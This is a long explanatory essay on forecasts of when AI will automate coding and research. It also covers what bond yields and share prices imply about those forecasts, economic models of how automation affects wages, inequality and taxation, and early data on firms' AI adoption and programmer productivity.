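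An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival was about 2030. By April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### Dating the automated coder from programmers' speed

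In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast as they would without AI. The method assumes that uplift minus 1, the speed AI adds, doubles at regular intervals.

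Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the added part doubled every five months and that an automated coder needed an uplift of 20. The added part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Inputs | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
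| Uplift is only 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold is the hardest input to define, but it matters least. An error in the doubling time matters more, and that figure comes largely from surveys in which programmers judge their own speed. If they always exaggerated to the same degree, the estimated doubling time would change little, but if they exaggerated more over time, the estimate would be too short.

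The three methods, based on horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this somewhat reassuring because he had chosen the inputs before calculating the results. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, and AI Futures Project concedes that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

### November 2026

METR's study of Anthropic, which implied a 1.7-fold speedup in progress from AI by November, changed the forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given such a speedup by then less than a 4 percent chance.

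All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. This is roughly an AI that makes a company prefer having no human researchers to having the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo's median for it had been 2031 in December 2025 and the end of 2028 in August. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It used several methods:

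| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only the model runs that match METR's speed-up | February 2027 |

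The February date deserves the least trust. A result that was very unlikely under the model suggests that something in the model is wrong, but this method assumes that the model is right and the world is following one of the model's rare fast runs. The date moves later when the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. The group investigated why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

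The other methods are not independent either, because most of them depend on data from one company. But they all place the date in the near future, even without assuming much further acceleration.

### Learning or overreaction

Good forecasters sometimes have to reverse themselves, so a median that moves three years later and then four years earlier can still be reasonable. But they should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Forecasters who expect next month's evidence to persuade them that AI will come sooner should already believe it, unless they also see a small chance of a large move the other way. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information and expected his next revision to be towards earlier dates. He was right, which suggests that in December he had moved too far towards later dates.

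Large swings in a forecast are not enough to show that the forecaster overreacts. If a forecaster starts at 30 percent and updates correctly until the question resolves, the squares of all the changes, including the final move to 0 or 100 percent, should add up to 0.21 on average (0.3 × 0.7). Someone who goes from 30 percent to 10, back to 30 and then to 60 reaches 0.33 if the event happens and 0.53 if it doesn't. That is more movement than expected, but it can happen by chance on one question, so showing that someone habitually overreacts requires many questions.

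Whether the November revision was too large depends mostly on how reliable METR's estimate is. A forecaster might start with a 20 percent probability that the world is on a fast path, and think that a speed-up like the one METR found had a 40 percent chance of occurring on that path and a 4 percent chance otherwise. If the forecaster is certain that the estimate is right, the probability of the fast path rises to 71 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that the study would have produced such a figure whether or not the speed-up was real, the probability rises only to 31 percent, so modest doubt about the study removes most of its effect on the forecast.

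There are reasons for doubt besides Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who sounded the alarm in November as a small world. They read the same studies and one another's posts, so ten of them changing their minds after one report is not ten independent pieces of evidence. Even among them, Paul Christiano's claim that a disaster killing very large numbers of people could reasonably come within six months is an outlier.

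Zvi also thinks some forecasters have gone too far, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. But he thinks they made a bigger mistake earlier by discounting what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own progress, so on his account November was a late correction. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, although six weeks before METR's report Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times.

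Redwood Research's forecasts have also moved both ways, for reasons that are easier to check because they concern public models. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put less weight on very early dates because progress that year had not been unusually fast. The later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shifted towards earlier dates after Claude Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 beat expectations. It treats one surprisingly good model as weak evidence, because some models are bound to be large jumps, and gives more weight to the second surprise.

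### Why some forecasters expect a longer wait

People may expect human-level AI to arrive late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because they think high scores will mean little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster benchmark gains than people who expected it later. But Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away, disagrees with Lifland mainly about what benchmark scores imply about progress towards it.

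Naam makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and that AI has done far worse on real work at OpenAI and Google. If he is right, a model that starts from METR's horizon starts from too high an estimate of what AI can do. His criticism applies less to the November forecasts than to the earlier ones because they rely less on horizons, but they rely more on employees' opinions and on Anthropic's AECI, which is also biased towards tidy tasks.

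The psychologist Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent. FRI's experts are a more useful comparison because they gave dates. Their median of 2050 is 23 years later than the AI Futures Project's, and differing definitions explain only part of the gap. Lifland and his colleagues give at least a 35 percent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, and such an AI should meet FRI's definition or come close.

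### The record so far

Predictions of when human-level AI will arrive have a poor record. Besides Good's, the clearest failure came from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted it for 2010 and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* nevertheless says that his method of comparing computers with the brain has a surprisingly good record, partly because Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used it around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Their dates look good because many people now expect AGI around then, but it has not arrived, so that judgment is premature.

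Some near-term forecasts can already be scored. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to 75 percent after more data came in. At 65 percent, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 become 32, so the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

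Progress relative to the forecast varied widely between measures, which a single figure for the pace does not show. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent against a forecast of 85 percent. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' original model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve they published, which contained an error. The estimate of AI's help to researchers changed most. It was far behind the scenario in the August grading and, on METR's figures, five months ahead of it in November.

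Other forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 FRI asked how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters said 2.3 percent and experts said 8.6 percent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Under the squared-error rule, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

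*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that in the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments that company heads promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Experts sometimes overestimated progress too. In a survey about 2025, respondents predicted that the best model would score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored 81. They also expected AI companies to earn about half of what they did.

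### What early answers can teach

Scores on such questions show who understands the current pace of AI, but they contain less information than the number of questions suggests. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten benchmark milestones a 20 percent chance, and six happen. If the milestones were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would do this badly less than once in 150 times. But one cause, such as a better way of training models, could lead to all six. The chance of a well-calibrated forecaster doing this badly by bad luck could then be closer to one in five.

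Scoring forecasts before the questions' deadlines also biases the results, because a question like "Will AI do this by 2030?" can resolve as "yes" in 2026 but as "no" only when 2030 is over. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a hundred such questions a 50 percent chance each, and fifteen have resolved by now, all fifteen are "yes" and the forecaster seems far too cautious. Counting only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this bias, as does asking for a separate probability for each year.

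Even a perfect record on benchmarks would not settle the dispute with Erdil, who doubts what benchmarks mean. Questions about real work would test his view better, such as whether a company has cut its research staff because AI does their jobs. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can also be checked soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated it as a testable claim and argued that it would probably prove false.

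The AI Futures Project's dates may be harder to score because, since August, its forecasts have explicitly assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anthropic has already postponed a training run, and a longer pause could follow. If no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027, the group could fairly say that its assumption did not hold. It could prevent a dispute by stating now how many months each month of paused training would add to its date.

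### Interest rates

Investors have a strong reason to think carefully about the future, because they lose money if they are wrong. Bond prices are especially interesting because the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, depends on how rich people expect to become. By a standard rule, it is roughly

real interest rate = impatience + expected growth of consumption

People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. If people discount the future by 1 percent a year and expect growth of 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. If they all expected growth of 30 percent, it would be 31 percent. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled.

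Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this to AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They noted that fear of extinction would raise rates too, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. A 2 percent yearly risk of extinction affects rates like a 2-percentage-point increase in the rate at which people discount the future. They also found that countries where people expect faster growth tend to have higher long-term real rates. When they first published the argument in January 2023, long-term real rates in the United States were below 2 percent, and they concluded that markets expected neither explosive growth nor extinction from AI in the next thirty years.

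The argument works against near-certainty but much less well against moderate probabilities. Suppose growth either stays at 2 percent for good or jumps to 30 percent after five years. The same rule, applied to bonds that make a single payment at the end, gives these real rates:

| Chance of the jump | 10-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
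| 50% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 17% | 26% |

A bond is worth most to its owner if explosive economic growth never comes, because that is when the owner will need the money. Its price therefore depends mainly on what happens without such growth, and even a 10 percent chance of explosive growth adds less than half a percentage point to the thirty-year interest rate. Changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily have a larger effect.

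Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) examines changes in American bond yields, instead of their levels, around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth, or came to think extreme outcomes such as extinction or vast abundance were less likely. Either would be an odd response to a better AI model. There were few releases, and other economic news in those weeks may explain some of the fall.

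### AI shares as insurance

Yields could also fall because investors expect AI to make other people rich. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an event that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical investor's share, leaving the investor 25 percent poorer. Investors who fear this will save more, which pushes interest rates down. With Chen's numbers, a 1 percent yearly chance of the event lowers the safe real rate by more than two percentage points. The basic rule predicts a rise instead, because it assumes everyone shares in the growth.

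The same fear raises the price of AI shares, which pay off just when the investor is losing income:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

If a fifth of singularities would kill everyone, the figures in the last row fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because insurance has no value to investors who don't survive. High prices for AI shares can therefore reflect fear as well as optimism.

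One cannot use the table to infer a probability from the stock market. Chen assumed the inputs, AI agents wrote most of the paper, and he says one of its three propositions is incorrect as written. Without a singularity, the model prices shares at about ten times annual dividends, while the S&P 500 has recently traded at more than seventy times. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but growing profits explain part of that difference, according to the paper.

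In the model, investors overpay for listed AI shares because they cannot buy the private companies that would gain most. This could be tested as those companies go public. Zvi's *AI #195* mentions that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. If insurance is an important reason for the high prices, older AI shares should lose some of their premium as more such companies list. They would keep part of it, since nobody can yet buy shares in companies that do not exist.

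### When prices would miss a singularity

Market prices could look ordinary before a singularity for three reasons. First, investors may be unaware that one could be near. METR's findings surprised people who study AI full time, so a pension fund's bond managers could easily have missed the possibility. This explanation becomes weaker as AI gets more front-page coverage, and AI company leaders already talk to investors constantly.

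Investors may also expect to gain nothing from being right. A trader who bets on extinction cannot collect, and one who expects abundance for everyone may not care about getting richer. But both could benefit beforehand by borrowing. Someone who expects 30 percent growth should want to borrow for thirty years at 3 percent and spend the money now. Ordinary people can borrow little this way, because banks lend against present income and property. Rich investors and governments can borrow much more, so normal interest rates are stronger evidence about their beliefs than about the public's.

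Finally, investors may want to make the bet but be unable to hold it for long enough. To profit from a rise in rates, a fund can borrow thirty-year bonds, sell them, and buy them back later for less. If rates first fall by one percentage point, the price of a bond with a single payment in thirty years rises by about 35 percent. The fund's lenders will then demand more cash, and its clients may withdraw their money, so the fund could go bankrupt even if rates rise a year later.

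## Economic models of who gains and who loses

The investors in Chen's model buy AI shares because they fear a singularity that makes the world richer but leaves them poorer. Economists use task models to study when growth could have this effect. These models treat production as a set of tasks, each performed by people or machines.

When machines take over a task, the people who did it compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. But automation also makes production cheaper, and the larger output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, which pushes wages up. It may also create new tasks that people do better than machines. Bazzichi and colleagues trace this account to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that demand for labour can rise or fall depending on which effect is strongest.

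### A wage that rises and then falls

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens as machines approach the last human task. A small version of their model has one unit of labour and one unit of machines. Machines are as good as people at the tasks they can do and useless at the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. If a is the share of tasks that machines can do, then up to a = 0.5

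output = 1 / (a² + (1 − a)²)

wage = ((1 − a) × output)²

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.47 | 1.38 | 94% |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 84% |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

At first, machines take over some tasks, people get more done on the others, and the wage rises. Once about 29 percent of tasks are automated, crowding workers into fewer tasks outweighs that gain, and the wage starts to fall. At 50 percent, output has doubled, but labour is no scarcer than machines. Each earns 1, which is where the wage started. Automating more tasks after that changes neither output nor the wage unless somebody builds more machines.

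Wages can fall late and suddenly. With ten units of machines and an elasticity of 0.2, the wage rises almost sevenfold until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then falls 85 percent from that peak by the time machines can do 91 percent. Decades of rising wages during automation are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks would prevent the fall in wages. They define tasks as small, unchanging units of work, such as reading an output and deciding whether to try again. A new job like prompt engineering only combines these units in a new way, so new jobs protect wages only if they include a unit that machines still cannot do.

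### Whether human work has a ceiling

So far the number of machines has been fixed. If people build more, labour becomes scarcer by comparison and wages rise. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the result as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race, starting from an economy where workers receive two thirds of income:

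| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise with output, by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly, then slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

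The scenarios differ mainly in whether human tasks have an upper limit of complexity, which Korinek and Suh measure by the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. The human brain is finite, so there may be a hardest task. If there is, and machines reach it, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In the simulations, the wage falls from 1.40 to 0.50. If full automation came overnight, output would rise by 31 percent while the wage fell by 64 percent. The 5- and 20-year timelines for full automation come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, not from the model.

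If there is no hardest task, the outcome depends on speed. The same numbers give these long-run growth rates:

| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% |
| 20% | None, after a collapse | 18% |

Up to 9 percent a year, faster automation is good for workers. Beyond that, people cannot build machines quickly enough to keep labour scarce. At 15 percent, wages still grow, but so much more slowly than output that the labour share shrinks towards zero. (Korinek and Suh write that it tends to one in this case, which their own growth rates contradict.)

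These rates require capital to grow by up to 18 percent a year indefinitely, which may be impossible if production needs an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh gave such an input 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. But when they let machines do research as well, better technology raised the wage of even a fully replaceable worker, and both output and wages approached infinity shortly after year 10. They expect both effects to matter but have no model that includes both, so they leave the long-run direction of wages open.

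An average wage also hides large differences between workers. In a version of the model where workers have unequal skills, machines overtake the least skilled first. A shrinking group at the top earns increasingly high wages, while everyone else's wage equals the price of machine labor. When machines acquire a skill, the people who have invested most in it lose the most.

### The price of computing as a limit on pay

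*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo concludes that no wage can stay above the cost of the computing that could do the same work.

If one accelerator, a chip for running AI, can do a worker's job and rents for 2 dollars an hour, an employer who pays the worker 30 dollars an hour saves 28 by switching. As more employers switch, workers have to accept less, and the wage tends toward 2 dollars an hour, where hiring a worker and renting an accelerator cost the same. The wage does not fall to zero, because each worker still frees an accelerator for something else.

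A worker who can do several jobs will choose the one that a machine would need the most computing to do. If the worker can repair pipes, and a machine would need 40 dollars' worth of computing and energy an hour to do that, the limit on the worker's wage is 40 dollars an hour. Better software does not necessarily lower this limit. If it halved the computing needed for every job, each accelerator would produce twice as much and could rent for twice as much, so the limit would stay the same. Workers lose when software improves faster at their jobs than at others.

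Restrepo thinks people may keep some work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality or crafts. But the limit on wages applies there too, since employers would automate the work if it paid more. People also cannot keep their wages high by specialising in what they do relatively best. If only people did some essential kind of work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would soon be worth using computing power to automate it.

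The labour share of income can fall towards zero without any fall in wages. Suppose 100 people each earn 2 dollars an hour, and 100 accelerators each earn their owners the same amount, so workers receive half of all income. If the number of accelerators rises to 10,000 and hourly earnings per person and per accelerator stay the same, the workers' share falls to about 1 percent.

That end may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. All living human brains together would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the economy's computing capacity, which would have to double 16 to 23 times to match them. This is a crude measure, because an AI system might need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

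Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would not have to accept lower wages outside it. He notes that the argument may fail if the workers also need land or energy and have to compete with AI for it.

The argument has another gap when applied to today's wages. In Restrepo's model, workers before AGI use no computing and receive all income. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with machines that make them more productive, and full automation reduces their wage to 0.50, the same wage they would earn if machines could do nothing. In both models, the wage without machines is the floor, but it can be far below what people earn now.

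In Restrepo's model, wages can still grow if AI does research, because technology then improves along with computing and raises everyone's pay. If computing grows by 20 percent a year and technology keeps pace, wages grow by 20 percent a year and output by about 40 percent. The model produces no singularity because Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. Korinek and Suh's model does produce one, because its growing economy builds ever more machines.

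### On the way to full automation

The limit on pay and the vanishing labour share describe the end of the process, when machines can already do all essential work. The transition could be smooth or rough. If AI systems learn to do jobs before there is enough computing to run them, employers automate gradually, and total wages rise throughout in Restrepo's model. If computing is plentiful but the software is missing, each breakthrough changes a labour market at once. People whose skills are still needed earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly when machines learn the last task that required those skills.

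Korinek and Suh find that a shortage of chips can make wages fall and then recover. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many tasks, people keep doing most of them at first because few chips are available. Wages fall as owners add chips. Once chips have replaced everyone in those tasks, further chips raise output without displacing anyone, and wages rise again. Wages that fall during a building boom can therefore recover later, provided that some tasks are left for people.

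Acemoglu expects much smaller effects. For his 2025 estimate, which covers ten years, he multiplies the share of work that AI can profitably take over by the saving on that work. If AI takes over 5 percent of work and makes it 15 percent cheaper, productivity rises by only 0.75 percent over the decade, roughly his estimate. According to Bazzichi and colleagues, he expects small effects because employers can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks and because most evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI.

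The same multiplication gives 25 percent if AI takes over half of all work and halves the cost of that work. Acemoglu's result therefore depends on what he assumes AI will be able to do. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the low estimates of AI's effect on growth consider only models like GPT-4, while the high ones assume AGI. The low estimates are therefore not evidence about an economy with AGI, though they may be right about slow adoption.

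People who can do the weak-link tasks that slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model could benefit greatly, as in the example where the wage rose almost sevenfold. The labour share could even rise, because people would spend most of their money on whatever remained scarce. Restrepo's result is consistent with this, since his limit applies only once AI can do those tasks too.

### Who owns the machines

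In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a single typical household does all the work and owns all the machines, so its total income rises even when its wage collapses. In reality, a wage collapse would hurt many people because they own very little.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because, when machines need workers, adding machines lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which counteracts the growth in inequality. A review of 2,419 estimates found that capital does not easily replace labour, which supports their view, at least for the United States. Full automation would remove this effect because machines would no longer need workers.

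The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63.

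Some kinds of capital would probably do better than others, however. Poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which don't help build robots. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. The fastest-growing AI companies may be privately held, and most people cannot buy shares in such companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

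Differences in saving also matter more when capital grows quickly. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 80 percent of its capital income while the other reinvests 40 percent. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the first family is 2.6 times as rich as the second after fifty years. At 20 percent, it is 36 times as rich. In a fully automated economy, the children of a family that wastes its fortune could not recover by working, as they can today.

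Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot but thinks it could settle at 70 or 80 percent. He argues that labour's share can reach zero only if machines replace labour perfectly or capital grows forever. Capital grows forever only if new machines always earn enough to cover both their loss in value and the return savers demand. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, every new machine must earn at least 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist.

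In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, machines earn 50 percent a year and lose 10 percent of their value. Raising that loss to 30 percent lowers long-run growth from 18 to 8 percent, and raising it to 46 percent stops growth. Albrecht is therefore right that a zero labour share is not assured. But hardware becomes obsolete quickly because better hardware replaces it, and the better hardware could also raise the return on new investment. Even an 80 percent share for capital would make income very unequal if ownership stayed as concentrated as it is now.

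### Countries that own little AI

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have many workers who lack good equipment, so imported machines and know-how raise their output quickly. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, expect this advantage to disappear when machines no longer need workers. A country with a tenth as much capital per person as a rich one will then still have a tenth in fifty years, however fast both grow, if they save at the same rate and earn the same return.

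Natural resources would help only a few countries. Resources earn about 5 percent of world income, so even if the poorest countries owned all of them, the share of world income they received from resources would stay small for a long time. Foreigners also own much of the resource wealth in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Restrepo's limit on pay suggests that wages could become more equal between countries even as total incomes diverge. If anyone could rent an accelerator that does the same work for 2 dollars an hour, a worker who earns 30 dollars an hour could lose more pay than one who earns 1. But a poor country could no longer grow richer by offering work at 5 dollars an hour, as some have done with call centres.

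O'Neill and colleagues cite one estimate in which AI barely changes world output but still widens the gap between countries. They argue that the gap is already visible in the AI supply chain, where workers in poor countries do much of the precarious work of preparing data while a few companies in rich countries keep most of the value. AI can therefore widen inequality between countries without full automation, but poor countries would stop catching up with rich ones only under full automation.

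### Taxes, shared ownership and transfers

Governments in rich countries get most of their revenue from taxing work. A 40 percent tax on wages raises 24 percent of national income when labour's share of that income is 60 percent, but only 4 percent when labour's share is 10 percent. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* recommends moving to consumption taxes as labour's share declines. A consumption tax with a constant rate works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, so it raises money from the rich without discouraging them from saving.

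Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital itself, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They acknowledge that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, would harm growth less. But it would not stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, and they worry that political power would become concentrated along with it.

Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying a capital tax. If savers require a 4 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax means that machines must earn 8 percent before tax. Companies then use fewer machines, and wages fall. In the small model above, with machines able to do 20 percent of tasks, halving the number of machines lowers the wage from 1.38 to 1.23. This is a good argument about the transition, but it does not apply to the end of Korinek and Suh's model. The wage there is 0.50 however many machines there are, so a capital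 tax slows growth but cannot lower wages.

One can use the same model to compare such a tax with shared ownership. Suppose full automation comes overnight, when there are 4.6 units of capital per worker, earning 40 percent a year after wear. A 25 percent tax on this income pays each worker 0.46 a year but lowers long-run growth from 18 to 13 percent. Alternatively, a public fund owns a quarter of the capital and reinvests enough to keep pace with the economy. The payments, added to a wage of 0.50, would be roughly:

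| | First year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% tax on capital income | 0.46 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Fund owning 25% of capital | 0.25 | 1.3 | 6.9 |

The tax pays more for about the first 14 years, and the fund pays more after that. Either would restore the old income of 1.40 within eight years. The comparison assumes that the fund already owns its shares, which favours the fund, and that nobody moves capital abroad, which favours the tax.

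Capital could leave a country that taxes it more very quickly. If two countries start with equal capital and investors put all new money into the one with lower taxes, that country has twice as much capital as the other after about eight years at a return of 5 percent, or in less than a year at a return of 100 percent. Trammell and Patel therefore think a capital tax would need strong international coordination, and they are not optimistic about getting it. Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax would not stop people from saving less. Land cannot move or shrink, but natural resources earn 5 percent of income, so a tax on them cannot raise more than that.

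A country that owns little AI can at least tax AI services when its residents buy them. Korinek and Lockwood support such taxes on final use, including taxes on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. They advise against taxing chips or robots during the transition because that would discourage investment. Their advice changes if AI systems come to own most resources and use them for purposes other than human consumption. A consumption tax would then raise little. In a simple model, the best tax on AI-owned capital is about 4 percent a year, the rate at which people discount the future.

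Governments could also protect wages by holding automation back, for instance by reserving jobs such as judge or priest for people. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that wants the fastest wage growth would start doing this in year 14. Wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. Little output would be lost at first, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have. Letting automation proceed and sharing some of the extra output through taxes would leave workers much better off, if the government could be relied on to do it.

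Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government pays everyone the same amount. They note that paying only people who work would make sense if people overlook some benefits of work, such as social contact or daily structure, when deciding whether to take a job. Restrepo mentions a universal income but also suggests treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns. O'Neill and colleagues favour a wealth tax and a basic income. They reject growth as a goal for rich countries, so they would be less troubled by a tax that slows it.

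Korinek and Lockwood list public funds and broad share ownership among the preparations to make before labour loses its role. A fund that buys AI shares early makes a large profit only if other investors have underestimated AI. If share prices already reflect the wealth to come, the fund pays full price but still insures the public against lost wages.

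## Observed effects on firms, jobs and output

Most American firms were still not using AI in mid-2026, so there was little reason to expect national statistics to show the large wage effects predicted by task models. AI's effects are easier to find in programming and perhaps in the hiring of young workers, though economists disagree about whether AI caused the changes in hiring.

### How many firms use AI

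Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they have recently used AI. In September 2023, 3.7 percent had, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. By the end of 2025 the figure was about 18 percent, but part of the rise came from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), and since then it has asked about AI used in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only for its advertising would probably have answered no in October and yes in December.

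Growth is therefore best measured separately under each wording. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports that, under the new wording, the share stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May. TechInformed, citing a government working paper, puts the share at just over 21 percent for the second quarter.

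The answer also depends on who is counted. The 18 percent figure gives a firm with five employees the same weight as one with 5,000. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises it to 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Allen also reports that in surveys of workers rather than firms, about 41 percent say they use generative AI for work. None of these figures measures how much work AI does, since someone who drafts a single email with a chatbot can count as a user.

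### More code, but not much more software

Programmers leave a record of each step of their work, so researchers can see where the gains from AI go. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues review before adding it to the program.

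One study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect, because early adopters were already more productive than other developers. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience, but took roughly nine months to double.

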